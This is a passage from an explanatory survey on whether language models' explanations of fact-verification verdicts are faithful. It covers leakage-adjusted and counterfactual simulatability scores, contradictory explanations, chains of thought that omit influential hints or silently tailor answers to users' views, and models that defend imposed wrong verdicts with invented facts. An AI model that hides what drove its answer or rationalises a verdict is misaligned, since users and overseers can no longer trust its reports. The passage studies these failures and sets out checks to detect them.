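Both studies are weak evidence of faithfulness because a proof encodes its verdict. Anyone who knows the automaton's table can work out the verdict from the proof, and observers would also predict every verdict correctly if the system showed them the verdict instead of a proof. Both teams excluded people who knew how proofs determine verdicts, so the studies measure how well people understand the proofs without training. This is worth knowing, but people would understand a proof just as well if BART had written the negation operator only because the claim contained "did not".

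An observer's wrong predictions are also hard to interpret, because readers can mispredict the verdict even when the proof shows exactly how the automaton reached it. ProoFVer's proof for the *Psych* claim contains two negations, so readers would see "Evidence span refutes claim span" twice. Most would presumably predict "refuted", but the automaton returns "supported".

### Adjusting for explanations that give away the label

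Free-text explanations can also reveal the label. For example, "having fun is the only thing that people are trying to do" revealed the answer "have fun". Hase and colleagues call this label leakage and designed the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score to limit its influence.

For each example $i$, the observer predicts the model's label three times: from the input $x$ alone, from the explanation $e$ alone, and from both. Let $s_i$ be 1 if a prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An example counts as leaking if the explanation alone is enough, so the leakage indicator is $k_i = s_i(e)$. The score is the average gain within each group, averaged over the two groups:

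$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i:\,k_i = k} \big(s_i(x, e) - s_i(x)\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of leaking examples and $n_0$ the number of others. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, with these invented results:

| Group | Examples | Accuracy from the input | Accuracy with the explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
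| Leaking | 80 | 70% | 95% | 25 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| All | 100 | 68% | 86% | 18 |

The raw gain is 18 points, but the adjusted gain is only $(25 - 10)/2 = 7.5$. Explanations that didn't give away the label made the observer's predictions worse, which the raw gain doesn't show.

Hase and colleagues trained T5, as the observer, to predict the models' labels. They hid either the input or the explanation in some examples so that T5 learned to predict from each one alone as well as from both together. They then scored their four T5 designs, and human explanations of human labels, in percentage points.

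| Source of the explanations | LAS, e-SNLI | Observer's accuracy, e-SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Observer's accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.31 | 98.36 | 14.73 | 90.11 |
| One network, label and explanation predicted separately | −15.83 | 93.72 | −7.07 | 81.05 |
| One network, label first | 4.34 | 99.97 | −1.31 | 92.31 |
| Two networks, explanation first | 0.55 | 93.87 | 3.76 | 82.21 |
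| Two networks, one explanation for each possible label | 6.74 | 99.84 | 10.32 | 88.53 |

The observer was more accurate with the label-first model's explanations than with human ones on both datasets. After the adjustment, however, the label-first model's score on CoS-E is slightly negative, while the human score is the highest in the table. In the worst design, the model wrote explanations without conditioning on a label, and the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the observer.

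The design with an explanation for each possible label came closest to the human scores overall. But it also gave unfaithful explanations on more e-SNLI inputs than any other design in Atanasova and colleagues' word-insertion test. The two tests measure different things, since an explanation can make a label easy to predict and still omit a word that changed the label.

LAS has its own weaknesses. By the T5 observer's estimate, human explanations leak about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E, so the small group that doesn't leak determines half the score. This makes the 95% confidence interval for the best design on e-SNLI wide, at ±4.53 points. The adjustment also doesn't remove the benefit of leakage. In the invented example, the 25-point gain in the leaking group may come entirely from explanations that state the label. Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault in itself,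 because a good reason for an answer will often point to that answer.

The scores also depend on the observer. When RoBERTa replaced T5 as the observer, the score for human explanations on e-SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09. When three of the researchers acted as observers for 600 data points, their scores for individual examples had a correlation of only 0.29 with T5's.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate how well each explanation showed why someone had picked the answer. Ratings were higher when the explanation alone gave away the label, but ratings did not correlate with LAS scores. People may therefore find an explanation satisfying because it makes the answer obvious, even though that is a poor reason to trust it.

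LAS can't correct for leakage in the studies of proofs. If the observer knows the automaton, every proof leaks its verdict, so the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined.

### Predicting answers to related inputs

Counterfactual simulation largely avoids leakage, because the observer has to predict a different output from the one being explained. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built such a test for language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In one of their examples, a model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, then explains its answer. The observer has to predict the model's answer for a second patient who differs only in age. If age affects the model's answer, a faithful explanation should make that clear.

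The observer sees the model's answer for the first patient in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeats it provides no new information. The measure is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is $0.08/0.30 \approx 0.27$. The observer is wrong in 30% of cases without explanations, and the explanations remove about a quarter of those errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations lowered accuracy.

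Mayne and colleagues used seven datasets, including medical records, census data and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. In six of the datasets, the related inputs are real records that differ from the original in at most two features. This avoids the odd sentences produced by inserting random words and tests combinations of changes as well as single ones.

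They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Five language models acted as observers, four of which were also among the 18. Every model's explanations helped on average. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and these are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
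| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |

Gains rose with size among the Qwen models, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning before the answer made little difference.

### Where the improvement comes from

An explanation could help an observer for reasons that have little to do with how the model works. Without explanations, observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so in 12% to 20% of these cases. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making observers more inclined to predict that the answer will stay the same.

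Better observers also benefited less from the explanations. The two strongest gained about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three. Their gains were still smaller after normalisation, at about 23% to 24%, compared with 33% to 36% for the others. Better observers can evidently work out some of the information in the explanations without them.

To test whether any reasonable explanation would work equally well, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the top three models in each of the five families. The gain fell in every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other families.

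In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on the employee's short tenure, while Claude's combined low salary, junior position, age and education. In the related input, the employee had more education and a longer tenure, and the two models gave different predictions. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

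This comparison is the best evidence that the explanations contain information about the model that wrote them. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained after the swap. Some of this remaining gain may also reflect the criteria the models actually use, since models with similar training may weigh the same features in similar ways. The rest could come from general help with the task, and the experiment can't separate the two.

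Mayne and colleagues go further and attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in a different test. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own.

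### Explanations that mislead every observer

Explanations that help on average can still do harm in some cases. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases in the ten models they give figures for. Their definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may only have failed to help.

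In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a self-driving car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. An observer who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

The average gain on these moral dilemmas was only 6.0%, and Gemma 3 12B's was −30.4%, compared with an average of 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. An overall score is therefore a bad guide to whether explanations are reliable for a particular kind of question.

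Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B repeatedly and calculated how well an observer would do by always predicting its most common answer. That observer would reach a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% from the explanations. Much of the model's behaviour was predictable, but its explanations lacked the information needed to predict it, or at least the observers couldn't extract that information.

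### Beyond yes-or-no questions about tables

The six datasets of records suit this kind of test unusually well because each input has between 8 and 13 features, and an explanation can help a lot just by naming the few that matter most. Claims and evidence have no fixed list of features. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, which don't come from a table, Mayne and colleagues found gains of only 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B.

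They also used only language models as observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier study by Hong and Roth, included human participants as well. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive but note that it covers a single domain.

In their later study, Hong and Roth tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters on questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5-mini, had to predict a model's answer to a second question about the same passage. Explanations written after the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by only 3 to 4 percentage points. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer, as measured by changing the input, raised it by 10 to 17 points. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer raised it the most, by 18 to 24 points.

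Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the reasoning included a statement that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. The observer can then predict that the model won't give a date, but the observer has learned more about the passage than about the model. So leakage can still occur in a counterfactual test if the explanation happens to answer the new question.

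Karvonen and colleagues built a harder test from unexpected behaviour on real users' prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The observer must predict whether an edit like this will change the behaviour. The researchers also trained models to explain such behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations often made confident but wrong claims about what an edit would change. Three tools for reading a model's internal activations gave observers no advantage, so the causes may be hard to find.

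For fact verification, Symmetric FEVER contains suitable pairs of inputs because it matches each claim with two contrary pieces of evidence. An observer could read a model's verdict and explanation for one input and predict its verdict for the other. If the model relies on the phrase "did not", an explanation that reveals this would correct the observer's prediction. But if the model compares the claim with the evidence, most observers will expect the verdict to change without reading any explanation. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would then barely improve their predictions, so a low score on this test would not show that the explanations were unfaithful.

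## How explanations written to fit a verdict go wrong

Explanations that help observers on average can still mislead them about a particular verdict. The risk is greatest when the model has already chosen the verdict, because it can then give any reasons that fit. Most of these explanations read well on their own, and people can see their faults only by comparing several runs of the model.

### Explanations that contradict each other

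A model should describe the same evidence in the same way whichever claim it is checking. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, using their e-SNLI pipeline, which predicts the label from the explanation alone. In one example, the premise is that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. The model generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside" for the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", but "Snowboarding is not done outside" for the hypothesis "The guy is outside".

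They found such pairs automatically, in three steps:

1. Turn an explanation into statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its words into a set phrase typical of another label.
2. Give each of these statements, with the premise, to a second model that works backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the new hypothesis and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements.

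From 9,824 test examples, this method produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 pairs by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which leaves about 443 pairs, or 4.51% of the test set. The method counts only exact matches, so it must miss many contradictions. Readers would also miss contradictions, since three searches by hand found none.

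In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind! Adversarially Detecting and Alleviating Inconsistencies*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) improved the first step by also adding negations and swapping in antonyms and unrelated nouns. On WT5-base, the small version of the label-first T5 model, their method found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI test examples, compared with 2.19% for the old one. Given a premise about a man riding a dirt bike, the model labelled "A man is on a motorbike" as entailment, with the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike", but labelled "The man is riding a motorbike" as contradiction, with the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike".

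Explanations that people rate more highly are not necessarily more consistent. On CoS-E, crowdworkers gave WT5-base's explanations a score of 0.55 and those of Rajani and colleagues' older model 0.43. But Jang and colleagues found contradictions for 0.95% of examples with WT5-base and 0.42% with the older model.

A contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that detects a dog in an image when answering one question but fails to detect it when answering another. Both explanations would then accurately reflect the model's faulty image recognition. In their pipeline, the sentence about snowboarding did lead to the wrong label. WT5 generates the label first, so it may have stated that a dirt bike is not a motorbike only because it had to explain the label "contradiction".

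Some explanations contradict themselves. *SMARTER* (2025), a paper on detecting toxic posts, describes T5 explanations that assert a label at the start and reject it at the end. These contradictions are much easier to catch, and the paper suggests using a small inference model to flag them for moderators.

A tester can check fact-verification explanations by keeping the evidence fixed and varying the claim. The explanation should give the same account of Magic Johnson's career whether the claim is that he played for the Lakers or that he did not. If the account changes with the claim, at least one version is wrong, and a reader who sees only one version has no way to notice.

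### Cues that explanations leave out

An explanation can be consistent and still omit what decided the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models changed their answers because of the cues but did not mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

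Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, and again with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the models disclosed 69.7% of influential hints, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly better at disclosing hints.

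Young's second method searched for keywords and asked a panel of three models about the remaining cases. The table gives the percentage of influential hints that the models disclosed, leaving out hints that only reordered the answers.

| What the hint claims | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
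| Tags in the question contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion is the second least disclosed hint by one method and the most disclosed by the other. The keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the professor. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds can pass the keyword search and fail Claude's check. Disclosure rates from different studies are also hard to compare because the studies can count disclosure differently. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

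Users of a fact-checking system usually see its final explanation but not its chain of thought. For *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 answers that followed a hint and searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for keywords that mention the hint. Both texts mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, only the chain of thought did in 55.4%, and neither did in 11.8%, so about two thirds of the final answers contained none of the keywords. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers. Keyword searches can miss paraphrases in either text, and Young is uncertain whether a more sensitive method would widen or narrow the gap.

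Cues can also appear in retrieved documents, which make up most of the input to fact verification systems. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's political or ethical views. They put the same text in either the user's message or a tool's output. The text either summarised the user's views or left the model to infer them from material such as emails.

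Gema and colleagues required more than a mention. The chain of thought had to state that the model was tailoring its answer to the user's views. If $C$ is the share of answers that follow those views, and $V$ is the share of these whose chain of thought states the decision, then the share of silent tailoring is

$$U = C(1 - V).$$

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the user's views. Silent tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common for cues from tools. Telling the models to attribute all information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message.

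They also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect the tailoring. It scored a tailored answer higher than an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the chain of thought raised this by one or two percentage points when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. So if a retrieved page biases a fact-checking system's answer, the system's reasoning may show little sign of it.

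Sometimes the reasoning does describe the influence but presents it as good judgement. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) covers tasks in which the model must stay faithful to a source document. In 65.1% of its chains of thought on what the paper calls opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation before departing from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without saying so. In fact verification, the verdict should be based on the evidence provided, so Claude's behaviour would be a serious error, but a reader who didn't know the instructions might well approve of the reasoning.

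### Defending a wrong verdict

A wrong verdict does the most damage when it comes with a convincing justification. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, measured how often LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, writes one. The model starts with a row of masks and fills in one token at a time, choosing the position where its confidence is highest. Each position can use information from all the others, so a researcher can fix the verdict and have the model fill in the justification, or the other way round.

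Devasier tested LLaDA on the 500 claims in the development set of AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with question-and-answer evidence. The model was given the correct evidence and allowed only the verdicts "supported" and "refuted". It got 86.2% of the verdicts right when the instructions put the verdict first and 89.0% when they put the justification first. In both cases it filled in the verdict within the first few steps, when most of the justification was still blank. A justification can therefore appear before the verdict in the text even though the model wrote it afterwards.

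Devasier then gave LLaDA a fixed, incorrect verdict and had it write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic (37% of all cases), invented facts (13%) or other errors (6%). Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the justifications into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

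One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence showed that she was appointed but gave no date. LLaDA justified the verdict "refuted" by writing that she was confirmed on September 26 instead. Another claim was that the UN had removed Jammu and Kashmir from its list of unresolved disputes. The evidence was that the territory had never been on the Security Council's agenda. LLaDA justified the verdict "supported" by treating "never listed" as "removed".

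The experiment forced verdicts on LLaDA that it would mostly have rejected, so the 56% figure does not measure how often it defends its own mistakes. A model that reaches a wrong verdict by itself may be more likely to find reasons for it. Justifications that contradict the verdict are less harmful, because an attentive reader can notice the mismatch.

Next, Devasier reversed the experiment by giving LLaDA the corrupted justifications, with words such as "true" and "refuted" masked, and having it fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it was given AVeriTeC's human-written justifications.

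The corrupted justifications lowered accuracy far more for supported claims (to 17.2%) than for refuted ones (to 73.4%). Devasier suggests that justifications for "refuted" retain revealing words such as "hoax" after the masking, while justifications for "supported" lose most of theirs. LLaDA's predictions therefore partly reflected label leakage, and perhaps also a general tendency to treat claims under scrutiny as false.

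In a separate experiment, Devasier prevented LLaDA from filling in the verdict until it had written a given share of its output:

| Share of the output written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 |
| 25% | 86.6 |
| 50% | 79.2 |
| 75% | 73.8 |
| 90% | 71.9 |

The first 10 to 16 of the 64 tokens were usually formatting, so at 25% LLaDA had hardly begun its justification. With longer delays, it often favoured the correct verdict early but switched away from it as the justification grew, which Devasier calls refinement drift.

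The fall in accuracy looks worse when compared with a system that always answers "refuted". The two accuracies for corrupted justifications average out to 57.3% only if about 71% of the claims were refuted. If the claims in the LLaDA test had the same mix, such a system would be right about 71% of the time, and LLaDA at the longest delay did hardly better.

### How an early verdict can still depend on its justification

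These results seem to conflict. LLaDA chooses its verdict before it has a justification, yet changing the justification changes the verdict. Both can be true because they describe different situations. In an ordinary run, the model picks the verdict $y$ from the claim and evidence $x$, using $p(y \mid x)$, and then writes a justification $e$ to go with it, using $p(e \mid x, y)$. When Devasier supplies the justification, the model has to use $p(y \mid x, e)$ instead. If its predictions fit together as one joint distribution, then

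$$p(y \mid x, e) \propto p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y).$$

Suppose the model gives "supported" a probability of 0.9 from the evidence alone. It then receives a justification that it would write with probability 0.01 after "supported" and 0.5 after "refuted". Multiplying each verdict's probability by that of the justification gives $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ and $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$, so the probability of "supported" falls to $0.009/0.059 \approx 0.15$. These numbers are invented, but justifications will also shift the verdict's probability in any such model that writes different justifications for different verdicts, including one that always picks the verdict first.

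The experiment with supplied justifications therefore shows that a justification can change LLaDA's verdict, but not that it does so in an ordinary run. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes a similar distinction for chains of thought, between whether a model needs its reasoning to reach the answer and whether faulty reasoning affects what it writes next. Refinement drift occurs because the justification does influence the verdict when the verdict is delayed. The verdict is still undecided while the model writes the justification, so each mistake in the justification can move the verdict away from the evidence.

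Devasier's experiments would be easy to repeat with BART. A researcher could start the output of a label-first model with the wrong verdict and let it write the explanation, or give an explanation-first model a faulty explanation and let it write the verdict. BART might justify a wrong verdict even more often than LLaDA did, because it learns from examples in which the explanation always fits the verdict before it. Hase and colleagues' design, which generates one explanation for each possible label, relies on this ability to justify any verdict. ProoFVer has no verdict token to replace, but its errors on identical spans suggest that it may also choose operators to reach a particular verdict.

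Refinement drift is less likely to carry over to BART. If BART generates the verdict before the explanation, mistakes in the explanation can't affect the verdict. They could if it generated the explanation first, but the two left-to-right models in Devasier's comparison showed little sign of this. When the justification came first, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 69.7% to 72.5%.

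Left-to-right models can, however, settle on a verdict before they finish writing their reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activations. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a monitor reading the chain of thought could. On hard, multi-step questions, the models' reasoning seemed more genuine. Checking a claim against evidence already found is often easy, so many fact-verification models may decide on a verdict before explaining it, even when they write the explanation first.

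### Reasons that may do no work

When a model's stated reason for rejecting an option is a missing fact, a tester can supply the fact and ask again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, did this with quiz questions about films and people, in which each candidate answer comes with a short profile. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to say which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* on the grounds that its profile "does not mention the director's death".

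Rastogi added a false sentence to that profile, saying that the director died in 2010. This supplied the information that the model's explanation had listed as missing, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. It did not switch when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or added either sentence to the profile of an option the model had not mentioned. The stated reason therefore seems to have affected the model's answer in this case.

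The overall results are less clear. In the main test, which used three models and four options per question, the supplied fact moved the choice to the edited option on 25 questions where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened on seven. This difference is statistically significant, but the two sentences had the same effect on more than 340 other questions. The difference did not clearly reappear with three other models, or with six options per question after correction for multiple tests.

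The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence, not the missing fact. In 36 cases with six options, the model switched to the rejected option when the sentence was added to that option's profile, but did not switch to an unmentioned option when the sentence was added there instead. The reverse happened in nine cases. The rejected option is often the model's second choice, so a small change may be enough to make the model switch to it. Without this control, a tester could mistake the effect of any edit for the effect of the stated reason.

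A choice that stays the same doesn't prove that the stated reason had no effect either. For example, if the added date of death is earlier than the rival director's, the model should still reject the film. Rastogi concludes that it remains unknown whether the stated reasons caused the original choices. However, about 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. A reader can catch these errors without running the model again.

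A tester can check an explanation for a "not enough information" verdict by adding the information that is supposedly missing. For example, when the explanation is that the evidence gives no date, the tester can add a sentence with a date that would settle the claim. If the explanation is faithful, the verdict should then change, but it should not change when the tester adds an irrelevant sentence in the same place.

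*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied reasons that follow a label instead of the text. Five models with seven to nine billion parameters judged which of two summaries of a document was better. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries, and two people who checked 100 pairs called more than 90 of them ties. The models judged summaries both without labels and with labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method.

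The judges never declared a tie when they gave a verdict directly. Without labels, Mistral 7B chose the first summary 550 times out of 1,000. When a label attributed that summary to a language model, Mistral chose it every time. But Mistral also chose the first summary every time when the labels were swapped, so it may have reacted to the presence of labels rather than their meaning. Tapwal and colleagues interpret the swapped-label results differently in different parts of the paper and give no confidence intervals.

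The judges' explanations also shifted with the labels. Even when Mistral gave the same verdict with and without labels, about 43% of its explanations used language that fitted the label. For three of the five judges, this figure was 10% or less. After seeing swapped labels and then the correct ones, the judges revised between 76% and 85% of their direct verdicts, although the summaries had not changed. They may have made some of these revisions simply because they were corrected.

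Asking for reasons along fixed criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, did not solve the problem. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, 48% to 70% of the explanations under this method praised qualities that fitted the padding, compared with 30% to 55% for direct verdicts. Results improved when the judge had to write notes quoting the text first, then score from those notes alone without editing them. Under this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the correct labels appeared, and 15% to 26% of explanations fitted the padding. The judges also declared far more ties, as the human annotators had, so they had fewer preferences to justify.

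### Telling these failures from ordinary mistakes

A wrong verdict with a faithful explanation is an ordinary mistake. The explanation shows where the model went wrong, and correcting that point should correct the verdict. The checks in the table look for cases where this doesn't hold. All but the last require the tester to run the model again, several times if it samples its answers. It is best to use more than one check, because different measures of faithfulness can disagree substantially about the same explanations, as Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*

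| Symptom | Likely failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two explanations describe the same evidence in incompatible ways | The model adapts its account to each verdict | Reword the claim and keep the evidence. A model with one mistaken belief will repeat it, while a model that adapts its account will change it. |
| The verdict agrees with an earlier verdict, a source's reputation or the user's views, and the explanation mentions none of these | The explanation omits a cue | Remove the cue. An ordinary mistake will remain, while a verdict that depended on the cue will change. |
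| The explanation cites a fact that is not in the evidence, or stretches what the evidence says | The model defends a verdict it has already reached | Correct the faulty step, then start the output with the opposite verdict. If the model keeps its verdict after the correction and also defends the opposite one, its reasons are following the verdict. |
| The explanation says that a particular fact is missing | The stated reason does no work | Look for the fact in the evidence. If it is missing, add a version that would settle the claim, and separately add an irrelevant sentence in the same place. Only the fact should change the verdict. |
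| The explanation praises qualities that fit a label, such as the name of a trusted source | The reasons follow the label | Hide or swap the label and keep the text. A misreading of the text will remain, while reasons that follow the label will change with it. |
| The explanation supports a different verdict from the one the model gives | The model reached its verdict separately | Give the explanation and the claim to another model and ask for a verdict. If it differs from the original, the explanation can't account for the original verdict, even if that verdict is correct. |

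## Training models to explain faithfully

A developer who finds that a model's explanations are unfaithful may want to train it to write more faithful ones. The training target for a verdict is the correct label, but it is much less clear what the target for a faithful explanation should be.

### Why human explanations are the wrong target

BART and T5 learn to explain by imitating target texts, usually human-written ones. These texts give the writer's reasons for the label, not the model's, so imitating them can even make the model's explanations less faithful.

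Suppose a model refutes the Magic Johnson claim only because it contains the words "did not", while the target text cites his 13 seasons with the Lakers. Giving a high probability to "refuted, because the claim contains *did not*" would raise the model's loss.

Training with a reward instead of target text doesn't help if the reward depends only on how convincing the explanation is. Cheah and colleagues make this objection to MARIO, an earlier method that rewards explanations from which another model can work out the correct label. A model trained this way may learn to leave its own biases out of its explanations, since mentioning them doesn't help the other model find the correct label. The same objection applies to the reward used to train FaithLens to write explanations for a weaker model.

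Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model reached its answer. A word that determines one model's answer may have no effect on another's, and further training can change which words matter. No fixed set of target explanations can therefore be faithful for every model. Cheah and colleagues instead compute a reward from the model's behaviour and use reinforcement learning to make higher-reward outputs more likely.

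### Rewarding explanations that mention what mattered

One of their examples is about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model has to say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. The training procedure is:

1. Record the model's answer to the original question.
2. Insert a factor, such as the word "secretly" before "stayed", and record the answer again. The factor is influential if the answer changes.
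3. Give the model the altered question and its own answer to it, and have it write an explanation.
4. Check by word matching whether the explanation mentions the inserted factor.
5. Give a reward of 1 if the factor was influential and the explanation mentions it, or if neither is true. Otherwise the reward is 0.

An explanation that cites the secrecy gets the reward if "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", and gets no reward if the answer stays the same.

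The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write 16 explanations for each altered question and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for explanation $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, the explanation's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

If the factor was influential and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Those four explanations have an advantage of about 1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58, so training makes the four more likely and the twelve less likely. If all 16 omit the factor, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method can therefore only strengthen a kind of disclosure that the model already makes occasionally.

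Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and Social IQa, a dataset of questions about everyday social situations. They used two other datasets only for testing: ComVE and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The inserted factors were either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and each model trained on only one kind. Half the examples in each dataset had an influential factor, so a model that always or never mentioned the factor would get an average reward of only 0.5.

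For comparison, they also used ordinary supervised training to teach the models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether the inserted factor had changed their answer. The table gives phi coefficients on test questions from the training datasets. The first two columns of figures compare the factor's actual influence with the yes-or-no answers, and the last compares it with mentions of the factor in the explanations.

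| Factor and model | Yes-or-no answers, untrained | Yes-or-no answers, after supervised training | Explanations, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, Llama | −0.013 | 0.537 | 0.536 |
| Random word, Qwen | 0.110 | 0.552 | 0.404 |
| Hint, Llama | 0.036 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Hint, Qwen | 0.032 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

The explanations' scores also started near zero, so reinforcement learning improved them a great deal. If misses and unnecessary mentions are equally common, a coefficient of 0.664 on balanced data means mention and influence agree for about 83% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

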